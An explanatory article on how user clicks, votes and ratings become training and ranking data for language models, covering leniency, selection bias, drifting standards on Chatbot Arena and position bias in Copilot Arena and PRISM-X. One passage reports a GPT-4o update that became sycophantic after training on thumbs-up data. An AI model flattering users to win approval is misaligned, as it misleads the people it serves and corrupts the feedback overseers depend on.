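# Biases in user preference feedback for language models: leniency, position, recency, length and random clicking

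## How do users' clicks become training data?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. After this training, it does not reliably follow instructions, so companies train it further on human judgments of its replies. Some of these judgments come from people hired to give them, and others come from users, who might give a ChatGPT reply a thumbs-up, vote for the better of two answers, or press a key to accept a line of suggested code. User feedback means any signal of approval from people using a model for their own purposes. Developers use it to rank models, to choose which version to release, and sometimes as a direct training target.

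Users' clicks reflect their biases as well as the quality of the reply. People rate generously, favour a reply for its position on the screen or its length, give more weight to what they read last, and sometimes click without reading. How much these biases affect the finished model depends on what each click records and what calculations are then applied to it.

### What a click records

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, star ratings and slider scores are all absolute ratings, in which a user judges one reply on its own. Stars and sliders allow finer distinctions than thumbs, but each user decides what four stars mean. None of these ratings records the user's reason. A user may click thumbs-up because the answer was right, because it was kind, or because the conversation was over.

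Most users don't press any feedback button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which users left on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers labelled messages with a heart 1 and all others 0, so a satisfied user who didn't react counted the same as an annoyed one. Hearts were also more common in some kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly retraining a chatbot in production, describes a similar problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model can predict the rating by recognising the task, without assessing the reply.

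In a pairwise comparison, a user picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote before seeing the models' names. The site uses pairwise comparisons because voters don't need their own scoring scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many different people. However, a vote doesn't record whether either reply was any good. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen reply is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers have often reduced the answer to a win or loss before training on it.

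Arena's voters have four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The last one adds an absolute rating to what is otherwise a comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model it as a threshold, with voters rejecting both replies when even the better one falls below the quality they will accept. In their data, about 17% of the 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanging models were "both are bad".

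A tie is harder to interpret, because it may reflect the question more than how evenly matched the models are. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that closeness in the models' ratings barely predicted whether a given battle ended in a draw. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely as usual on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, where any competent model gives the same answer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), by contrast, found ties clearly more frequent between closely matched models (a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and the gap between its models). Both findings can be true, because averaging over hundreds of votes per pair can reveal a pattern that is hard to detect in single votes, where the question matters more.

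Users can also provide feedback without giving an opinion, as when they accept a code suggestion. In the code editor Cursor, a model proposes the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports over 400 million requests a day. Rejected suggestions provide data too. But an acceptance shows only that the edit looked right at the time, and the programmer may delete it a minute later.

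### Users and paid raters

According to Lambert, paid raters, people hired to judge replies, still generate the datasets for the most popular models. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the project described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They passed a screening test, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat. Even so, they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. They were also judging replies to other people's prompts, so they had to guess what those people had wanted.

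Users know what they wanted, but they have no instructions or supervisor, and they usually have other things to do. They are therefore good judges of whether a reply met their need, but less dependable judges of whether it was true. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of Arena battles, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. These experts agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

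Users also have different motives. People visit Arena to compare models, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers. A ChatGPT user wants an answer, and a programmer in Cursor wants to finish a function. A model trained on feedback from one of these groups learns what that group approves of. If the mix of users shifts, the average rating can change even if the replies stay the same.

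### From votes to a ranking

To turn votes into a leaderboard, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a single strength score. If a and b are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The log-odds of a win for A (the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal a − b. If A's score is a = 1.2 and B's is b = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the odds are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, and A should win 69% of the votes. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%, because only the difference matters.

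The scores are unknown, so a computer searches for the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes, under the rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes Arena's method as counting a tie as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two models' scores together. That is a mistake if ties depend mostly on the question, and Tang and colleagues did find that rating systems predicted later votes slightly better, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, when they did not update scores after a tie.

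Giving each model a single score is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order. The scores are therefore a better guide to which model is ahead than to the size of the gap between a new version and its predecessor, which is the comparison developers care about most.

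### From votes to a trained model

A reward model applies the same formula to single replies. It is a model trained on human judgments to predict which reply people will prefer, and it stands in for those people during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the recipe on simulated robots and Atari games, with contractors who compared video clips one or two seconds long. Other researchers then applied it to language models, to continue a text in a given style and to write summaries. InstructGPT followed their method on a much broader range of tasks, in three steps:

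1. Contractors wrote good replies to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Each ranking splits into pairs, with a chosen and a rejected reply in each. The reward model reads a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, and training adjusts it until the chosen replies get the higher numbers. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the person made. If the reward model gives the chosen reply 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the penalty is 0.37. With the two numbers swapped it is 1.17.
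3. The language model wrote replies to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A second penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its state after step 1.

No person judges the individual replies in step 3. The reward model applies whatever pattern it learned from the earlier choices, sound or not, to every reply the language model writes.

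User clicks can enter this process at several points. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the chance that a message would receive a heart, using a million messages in which they had raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then combined it with two reward models trained on paid raters' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The *CharacterFlywheel* team judged such signals too easy to exploit for direct optimisation, and uses them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

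Cursor doesn't use a reward model. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of its rewards: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.05, so showing it is slightly better than showing nothing. The break-even point is a 25% chance of acceptance. Users' keystrokes feed back into the model within about two hours.

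### The vote equation

The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for anything except strength. For a single vote between replies A and B, the following version makes room:

log-odds of a vote for A = Q + P + L

Q is the quality difference, meaning how much better A is than B for this user, including the value of any useful extra content. P is the position term, which is positive when A is in the favoured place on the screen and negative when B is. L is the length term, which is positive when A is longer and covers only the preference for length beyond the value of the added content. LMArena's published ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, supports similar extra terms through an extension for contextual features, which the site uses to adjust its leaderboards for style.

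Some votes have nothing to do with the replies. If a share r of all votes is like this, and these votes fall evenly on A and B, then

share of votes for A = (1 − r) / (1 + e^(−(Q + P + L))) + r/2

Christiano and colleagues built the same correction into their reward model, with r set to 10%, because they reasoned that people make errors at some constant rate no matter how obvious the right answer is.

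The equation can separate noise from bias. Suppose two replies of equal quality (Q = 0) appear in balanced positions, with no random clicks, and A's greater length is worth L = 0.3. A will win about 57% of votes in the long run. After 100 votes the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the result could still be consistent with an even match. After 10,000 votes the margin is one point, and A looks clearly better. The extra votes reduced the noise but left the length bias in place, which made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

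Noise alone can make comparing models expensive. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* puts the number of judgments needed to tell closely matched models apart in the thousands. Given enough money and time, though, collecting more judgments can solve this problem.

Whether an influence on votes acts as noise or bias depends on how the votes were gathered. Users' preference for the reply on the left mostly cancels out in the ranking if models are assigned to sides at random, because it helps each model about equally often, but it consistently favors a model that always appears on the left. Users' preference for longer replies rarely cancels out, because some models write longer replies than others wherever they appear.

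Random clicks add noise, but they also shrink the estimated gap between two replies. With Q = 0.8, the other terms at zero and r at 10%, A's share falls from 69% to 67%, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit would estimate the gap as 0.71 instead of 0.8. Collecting more votes will not correct this error, although the better reply still comes out ahead.

### When is a preference a bias?

All of this assumes that Q has a true value to compare the votes with, but nobody observes it. We can estimate only the sum Q + P + L from the votes. If users choose the longer reply 57% of the time, perhaps the length swayed them, or perhaps they wanted the extra detail. The first explanation adds 0.3 to L and the second adds it to Q, but both predict the same votes.

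Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a set of preferences and a "planner", which is everything that turns preferences into behaviour, including biases. Any set of preferences can produce any behaviour, given the right planner. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because someone who pursues a goal competently is about as simple to describe as someone who pursues the opposite goal in a perfectly backwards way. Inferring preferences therefore also requires what they call normative assumptions, which are judgments about what people really want or how they go wrong that observation alone cannot supply.

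Hardly anyone wants a reply because it is on the left, so an effect of position is easy to call a bias. An effect of length is harder to classify, because longer replies often do contain more information. Researchers can compare users' choices with an outside standard, such as experts' fact checks, or change one feature of a reply and leave the rest alone. These methods narrow the dispute but don't end it, because someone still has to decide that the expert's verdict is the one that counts, and the two experts in the Arena check disagreed with each other in 10% to 21% of cases.

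## How generous are user ratings, and does the standard stay fixed?

Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 563,612 of these ratings from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share of users who were satisfied may be different, because some people may click thumbs-up on replies that don't deserve it, and some unhappy users may leave without clicking anything. Users may also have expected more from a chatbot in 2025 than in 2024, so the same percentage could reflect different levels of quality in different months.

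### Leniency, acquiescence and selection

Leniency is a rater's tendency to give better absolute ratings than the quality warrants. Suppose each user clicks thumbs-up whenever a reply's quality reaches their threshold. If a reply has a quality of 6 out of 10, a user with a threshold of 4 approves of it and a user with a threshold of 7 doesn't, though the two may rank all replies in the same order. To call the first user lenient or the second strict, we also need a view of where the threshold should be.

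Acquiescence is a habit of agreeing whatever the question, and a pop-up that asks "Was this reply helpful?" encourages it. To detect it, a company could ask a random half of its users the opposite question, such as "Did this reply leave out something you needed?" A lenient user would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, while an acquiescent user would tend to answer yes to both. With thumb icons, users have no statement to agree with, so acquiescence is probably a smaller problem there than in yes-or-no surveys.

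Selection, or who chooses to rate, can make the average badly wrong even when every rating is accurate. This happens if satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates. Suppose 70% of 100,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied ones click, the company receives 700 thumbs-up and 900 thumbs-down, so 44% of its ratings are positive. If the two click rates are swapped and satisfaction stays the same, it receives 2,100 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, so 87.5% are positive.

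The general rule is

odds of a thumbs-up among ratings = odds that a user is satisfied × (click rate of satisfied users / click rate of dissatisfied users)

In the example, the odds that a user is satisfied are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Dividing the odds by three gives 0.78, a probability of 44%, and multiplying them by three gives 7, a probability of 87.5%. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more ratings doesn't narrow this range.

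We can also use the formula to work out the share of satisfied users from the ratings. Claude's 79.8% corresponds to odds of 3.95. If satisfied users were three times as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, only 57% of users were satisfied. If they were a third as likely to click, 92% of users were satisfied.

### How often do people rate chatbots?

To narrow that range, we would need the two click rates, which are hard to find. Sharma and colleagues don't report what share of Claude conversations received a rating, although they warn that the people who rate are a self-selected group. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, report the share but not the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down. They studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks in 2025. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left at least one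 rating in about 2% of conversations.

No company appears to have published both numbers for the same chatbot. Even both wouldn't be enough, because the formula requires separate click rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, and a company's logs don't record how satisfied the users who didn't click were.

Users' written messages give a different impression from their clicks. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each message that a developer sent after a reply. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, with most of the rest neutral. The classifier agreed with human readers on 75% of a small test sample. Negative messages were probably more common because a developer who is unhappy with some code has to write again to get it fixed, while a happy one can carry on working. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) offers the same explanation for its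 finding that only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) hand-labelled conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of chatbot logs, and also found that positive feedback was rare and that later messages often contained complaints.

The products and their users differ, so we shouldn't make too much of the contrast with Claude's 80%. Still, it shows why a company should hesitate to treat any one kind of feedback as a survey of its users. People have a practical reason to write down a complaint but hardly any to report that everything went well.

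We can't tell from this how much of Claude's 80% is leniency. The closest evidence is in another part of the work by Sharma and colleagues, who used automated classifiers to look for conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief because of what Claude wrote. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs, and the transcripts of those conversations often contained signs of regret. So users seem to mark Claude down for harm they notice, but they can't do so for an error they have come to believe, and their approval is then more generous than the reply deserves. However, the finding covers a small and unusual set of conversations and doesn't measure how lenient users are in everyday use.

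### What did the silent customers think?

Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to measure selection directly. They obtained a year of text chats, 173,886 in total, between customers with questions about Samsung phones and the company's human support agents, a setting similar to a chatbot. A survey at the end of each chat asked customers to rate it from one to five stars, and only 16.2% did. Of those ratings, 45% were five stars, 14% were one star, and 79.7% were three stars or more.

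The setting rules out two common causes of inflated ratings. Everyone was already a Samsung customer, whether or not they rated the chat, so the ratings weren't inflated by the tendency of people to buy products they already like. Customers also never saw earlier ratings, so they couldn't copy them.

To estimate what the other customers would have answered, the researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats. It processed the words of each chat in order, along with markers for short, medium and long pauses, and predicted whether the customer was dissatisfied, defined as giving one or two stars. On rated chats not used in training, it identified 82.5% of the dissatisfied customers, and 78% of the customers it flagged were dissatisfied. It classed 54.5% of the customers who hadn't answered the survey as dissatisfied, compared with 20.3% of those who had.

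If these figures are accurate, about 25% of satisfied customers answered the survey, compared with 7% of dissatisfied ones. The pattern is the same as in the second version of the worked example above, with a slightly larger gap between the two rates.

The 54.5% is a count of predictions, unlike the 20.3%, which is a count of real ratings, so the network's errors could have distorted the comparison. The published accuracy figures imply that the network wrongly flagged about 20% of the customers who weren't dissatisfied. If d is the true share of dissatisfied customers, the network should flag 0.825d + 0.20(1 − d) of all customers. Setting this equal to 0.545 gives d = 0.55, so correcting for the known errors hardly changes the result.

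But this correction assumes that the network makes the same mistakes on silent customers as on raters. The researchers had three people read 100 of the unrated chats. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network's agreement with the readers' majority verdict was only 0.296, compared with 0.508 among the readers themselves. If the network wrongly flagged 40% of the contented silent customers, perhaps because hurried people write like annoyed ones, the true share of dissatisfied customers would be 34%, still well above 20%. If it wrongly flagged 47%, the difference between raters and silent customers would disappear. I take the study as fair evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for its size.

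It's also unclear how far the result carries over to chatbots. A Samsung customer had just spent 15 minutes with a person, who thanked them and asked them to fill in the survey. Claude users don't get a request from a person, and some may find it more natural to give a bad rating to a machine than to a person.

### The same models, judged more harshly

If selection and leniency stayed constant, a company could still compare this month's ratings with last month's. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether voters' standards change over time. Many models on the site were fixed versions, either dated releases that a company had promised not to change, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, or open-weight models, which stay the same because anyone can download them. Voters judged pairs of these models repeatedly over more than a year. After removing every name that could refer to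 a changing model, the researchers had 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

In their threshold model, a voter who perceives qualities q_A and q_B in the two replies, and accepts nothing below r, clicks "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose A's quality is 6 and B's is 5. The voter picks A if r is 5.5 but rejects both if r is 6.5, even though A still looks better. So a rise in r should produce more rejections without changing which model people prefer. Closer scrutiny could also produce more rejections, because a voter who notices more flaws in the same reply perceives its quality as lower. The researchers count both as voters becoming pickier, since they can't distinguish the two from the votes.

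In an analysis that compared each pair of models only with itself over time, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two replies, while the share of ties didn't change. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share was flat in 2024, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month. The margin of error allows a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the period, while rejections rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and then partly recovered, but the site had few votes and few models at the time. The evidence that the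 ranking held steady therefore comes mainly from 2024.

Harsher verdicts on unchanged models don't have to come from the voters. People might have asked harder questions, companies might have changed how they ran the models, or the website might have changed. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should have removed the rise if one of these were the cause:

| Possible cause | What the researchers did | Remaining rise (points a month) |
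| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder or different prompts | Adjusted for language, code, maths and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| | Kept only easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Kept only dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases | 1.41 |
| | Kept only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Compared votes only within the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
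| Different voters | Compared each voter only with themselves | 1.90 |
| | Compared the same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |

The estimate shrinks in some rows, but it never gets close to zero. Differences between prompts seem to me the most likely thing for the analysis to have missed, because the data contain labels for each prompt but not its text. Two questions can both be labelled "complex" even though one is much harder. Under the usual assumptions, the researchers calculated that such hidden differences would have to be about 36 times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole rise. When they assumed that prompts could matter much more, a rise of about one point a month remained.

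The last two rows of the table are important because earlier research on product reviews mostly blamed falling ratings on a changing crowd, with enthusiasts arriving first and sceptics later. That can't explain why the same voter became harsher. Practice at spotting mistakes on Arena seems to explain a little of the change, since the rise within voters drops from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month after adjusting for the number of earlier votes. But newcomers became harsher too. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". They must have brought most of that harshness with them, either because they had used better AI elsewhere or because later arrivals were a different sort of person.

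Chen and colleagues found that voters were no harsher on the next pair after seeing a very strong model. The website chose the models, so this works much like an experiment. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When each voter was compared only with themselves, it fell by 0.25 percentage points, so if anything voters became slightly more lenient. This is evidence against a quick contrast effect, and fits a standard that shifts slowly with everything a person has used. The test could only include people who voted more than once.

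However, this doesn't prove that better AI caused the change. The average strength of Arena's models rose in almost a straight line over the period, so we can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily, such as press coverage of AI mistakes. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes stayed about the same (19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end), even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

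Arena identified voters by network address, so "the same voter" might be several people in one office, and one person might count as two voters at home and at work. The data also end in August 2024, and models have changed a lot since then. The rise can't have continued at the same speed for long, because at about 21 points a year, voters would reject both replies from an average unchanged pair every time within about four years. It isn't known when the rise levelled off.

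Ratings can also become more generous over time instead of harsher. Chen and colleagues cite research by Filippas, Horton and Golden on an online labour market, where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. This rating inflation makes scores less informative over time. One plausible reason for the difference is that a bad score can keep a freelancer from getting their next job but does not harm an anonymous chatbot.

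The thumbs-up share of Claude's ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, but the trend is hard to interpret because both the models and the mix of conversations changed. Anthropic released new models during that year, and software development, the largest category, made up a smaller share of conversations. The models improved by more than the ratings suggest if users' standards also rose, and by less if users became more lenient or dissatisfied users stopped rating.

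### Keeping the standard fixed

The most direct way to deal with a drifting standard is to keep some unchanged reference models in use, measure how much harsher people become towards them, and subtract that change from the ratings of everything else. Suppose users rejected 15% of a chatbot's replies in January and 19% in March. If rejections of the reference models rose by 3.5 percentage points over the same months, only half a point of the chatbot's increase can be attributed to the chatbot itself.

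Chen and colleagues tried this on eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. The share of "both are bad" votes rose clearly for seventeen of them, and by an average of 1.40 points a month across all eighteen. A company tracking raw rejection rates would have concluded that nearly all of its unchanged models were getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it. Subtracting this drift reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a clear upward trend and one now had a clear downward trend.

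Keeping old models in use as a reference means giving some users worse replies than they could have had. People also bring new prompts to old models, so a change in what they ask could look like a change in their standards. Chen and colleagues suggest that showing people a fixed set of prompts and replies would be a stricter test. Comparison with old models also corrects only for drift, so it doesn't help if users were too generous from the start or if only satisfied users click. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings addresses the selection problem better, provided that most of them answer.

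It is also unclear whether a company should remove all of the drift. If people now use chatbots for more demanding work, a reply that was good enough in 2023 may no longer meet their needs. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both a corrected and an uncorrected figure. If a developer pools thumbs-up from several years as training data, the right choice depends on whether the aim is to match what users want now or to hold to a fixed standard.

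Centring, a simpler correction for leniency, subtracts each rater's average from their scores. If a generous user gives three replies 5, 5 and 4 stars and a strict user gives the same replies 3, 3 and 2, both end up with +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67, which removes the difference in generosity. This needs several ratings from each person, and chatbot users rarely provide them. The 372 developers at Google left about 200 ratings in nine weeks, or roughly one for every two people. A user with a single rating gets a zero after centring, whatever they thought of the reply. Centring can also remove real differences in quality, since a user may have a high average because they received excellent replies. It doesn't stop drift either, since comparing each Arena voter with themselves is a form of centring, and the rise of 1.90 points a month remained.

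Re-anchoring is meant instead to keep the meaning of the scale fixed by describing each step in the interface, for example "I could use this without changes" or "I had to correct a mistake". Chen and colleagues cite work by Garg and Johari, also on an online labour market, as evidence that this can counter drift. It should help most when the descriptions refer to something users can check. Users can change their minds about what "excellent" means, and even a rating of "without changes" depends on how closely they looked. Longer descriptions also take more effort to read, which may change who bothers to rate.

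Pairwise comparison avoids the rating scale. If a user is equally generous to both replies, adding c to each score, the generosity cancels out, since (q_A + c) − (q_B + c) = q_A − q_B. This is why the stronger model on Arena could keep its share of decisive votes in 2024 while voters rejected more and more pairs. A decisive vote doesn't show whether either reply was acceptable, so Chen and colleagues propose asking for a forced choice and, separately, whether each reply is good enough. Answers to the second question would still drift, but rejecting both replies would no longer remove a vote from the comparison.

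Comparisons don't remove selection bias, because they only include users who are willing to read two replies and vote. The website also has to put one of the replies first.

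## Does a reply win because of where it is shown?

Position bias, the term P in the vote equation, is how much a reply's place on the screen changes the chance that people choose it. It was very large in Copilot Arena, a free extension for the code editor VS Code that suggests code as a programmer types. Most such tools show one suggestion at a time, but Copilot Arena shows two from different models, one above the other. The programmer can press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the code.

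In the first results, which Arena published in 2024 after about 10,000 votes, 82% of the completions that users accepted had been on top. The extension decides at random which model's completion goes on top, so without position bias the share would have been about 50%. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a share of 86% after 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

Arena cites the median time between seeing the completions and accepting one, 7 seconds, as evidence that users were reading them. In the later data, people took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. Those who picked the bottom one took longer when the two completions were very similar, which suggests they were comparing them, but those who picked the top one did not. Six seconds is long enough to read a few lines of code, but many of the people who picked the top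 completion may have read only that one and found it good enough. A sizeable minority could also have pressed Tab at once, without reading, and the median could still be 6 seconds.

### Did every model gain equally from the top place?

In Arena's figures, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of its votes when it was shown on top and 23.4% when it was shown on the bottom. Google's Gemini Flash won 85% on top and 12.8% on the bottom, so the gap between the two models was much larger when they were on the bottom.

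There are two simple ways to model the advantage of the top place. It might add a constant bonus to a completion's log-odds of winning. If two completions are equally good and the top one wins 82% of the time, the bonus is ln(82/18) = 1.52. Alternatively, a fixed share of people might always press Tab while everyone else chooses on merit. If 64% always press Tab and the other 36% split evenly, the top completion again wins 64% + 18% = 82% of the time.

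Under either model, we can work out how good Sonnet and Flash were from their top votes alone or from their bottom votes alone, and the two answers should match:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage over opponents in log-odds, assuming a bonus of 1.52: from top votes | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| The same, from bottom votes | 0.33 | −0.40 |
| Share won among people who choose on merit, assuming 64% always press Tab: from top votes | 63% | 58% |
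| The same, from bottom votes | 65% | 36% |

Sonnet's results are nearly the same in both places, but Flash comes out better than its opponents in one and worse in the other. Changing the size of the bonus (1.52) or the share of automatic Tab-pressers (64%) doesn't fix this. A constant bonus would make the gap between Sonnet and Flash the same in log-odds in both places, but it was 0.14 on top and 0.73 on the bottom. A fixed share of automatic Tab-pressers would make the gap the same in percentage points, but it was 1.7 on top and 10.6 on the bottom.

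These rates are harder to compare because they are averages over different opponents. Sonnet sometimes faced Flash but never itself, and the mix of opponents may have differed slightly between the top and bottom positions. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine models, each rate is based on about 1,100 votes, with a margin of error of two or three points. But Arena chose this pair to show a contrast, so the other seven models may have followed the simple rules more closely.

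The figures fit even less well with the idea that people accept the top completion if it's good enough and look at the bottom one only if it isn't. If g is the chance that a model's completion is good enough, replacing Flash with Sonnet on the bottom multiplies the odds of winning by g_Sonnet/g_Flash. On top, it multiplies them by the same ratio and again by (1 − g_Flash)/(1 − g_Sonnet), so a better model should gain more on top than on the bottom, but Sonnet's advantage was larger on the bottom. Arena had no explanation at the time. Flash's completions may have looked fine at a glance but rarely given anyone a reason to press the second key.

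### Four panels and a slight lean to the last

Position mattered much less in an experiment where people took part specifically to compare models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies for an earlier study. They earned £12 an hour, so they count as paid raters, although they wrote their own prompts. The experiment mainly tested personalisation. Each person compared four versions of Meta's Llama model: a generic one, one trained on the whole group's earlier ratings, one also adapted to that person's own ratings, and one given a description of the person in its instructions.

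Each participant completed four rounds, one each on anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed one prompt, saw four models' replies in separate panels and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated the conversations. The researchers hid the models' identities behind labels such as "Model A" and randomised their order.

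With no position bias, each panel would rank first in 25% of the final rankings. The actual shares were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%, and only the last panel differed clearly from the first. Among rounds won by either the first or the last panel, the last won 54%, an advantage of about 0.17 in log-odds. This is roughly a ninth of Copilot Arena's 1.52 and favours the opposite end. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who read from left to right may pay more attention to the right of a layout. People may also have read the last panel last, in which case part of the effect comes from reading order.

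Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated users, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's profile and having it play that person. When GPT-4o ranked the conversations that the real participants had held, it put the first model top 33.8% of the time and the last model 15.0%. When it also held the conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Using these simulations to estimate position bias in people would get the size badly wrong and the direction backwards. This is probably because GPT-4o receives the four conversations as one long text, while people see four panels at once. Other language models used as judges also favor the first reply. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) had such models judge each pair of replies in both orders, and they chose the first reply both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%.

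The simulated users still got the overall strengths of the four models almost exactly right, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the results from people. This was because random order spread the simulated users' bias evenly over the models. They were much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer, because there the bias could not cancel out.

### Left and right in chat arenas

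Few chat arenas publish how often the reply on each side wins. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) comes closest by reporting wins by label, using 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. The reply labelled A won 49.94% of the votes that picked a winner. If A always means the same side of the screen, position bias on the site is at most about a third of a percentage point.

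However, Zilinskas and colleagues describe the even split as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the published dataset. If its creators shuffled the labels A and B after users voted, the split would be close to 50% however strongly users favoured one side. The even split therefore may not measure users' position bias.

Showing the same pair twice gives better evidence about individual judgments. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of language models in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the two replies swapped. The human evaluators gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, and did not particularly favour either option. However, they had agreed to judge replies for a study, which gave them more reason to read both than a programmer has while writing code.

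### Why the effect varies so much

Effort may be one reason programmers favor the suggestion accepted with Tab. Accepting the other takes two keys, Shift+Tab, and programmers who have used other coding assistants are already used to pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. In PRISM-X, all panels were equally easy to choose.

Reading order probably also matters. When replies are stacked, people reach the top one first and can stop there. This is often sensible, because reading the second reply takes several seconds and gains them little if the two are similar. PRISM-X participants, by contrast, had to talk to every model before ranking them, and the researchers paid them for their time.

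In Copilot Arena, Tab always accepted the top completion, so we can't tell from the votes whether users favoured it because accepting it took less effort or because they read it first. The developers could test this by swapping the keys for a random half of users. If those users mostly accepted the bottom completion, the key would be the main cause, and if they still favoured the top one, the main cause would be reading order. Requiring the same number of clicks for each completion would be fairer than either key assignment, but it would slow down people who are trying to work.

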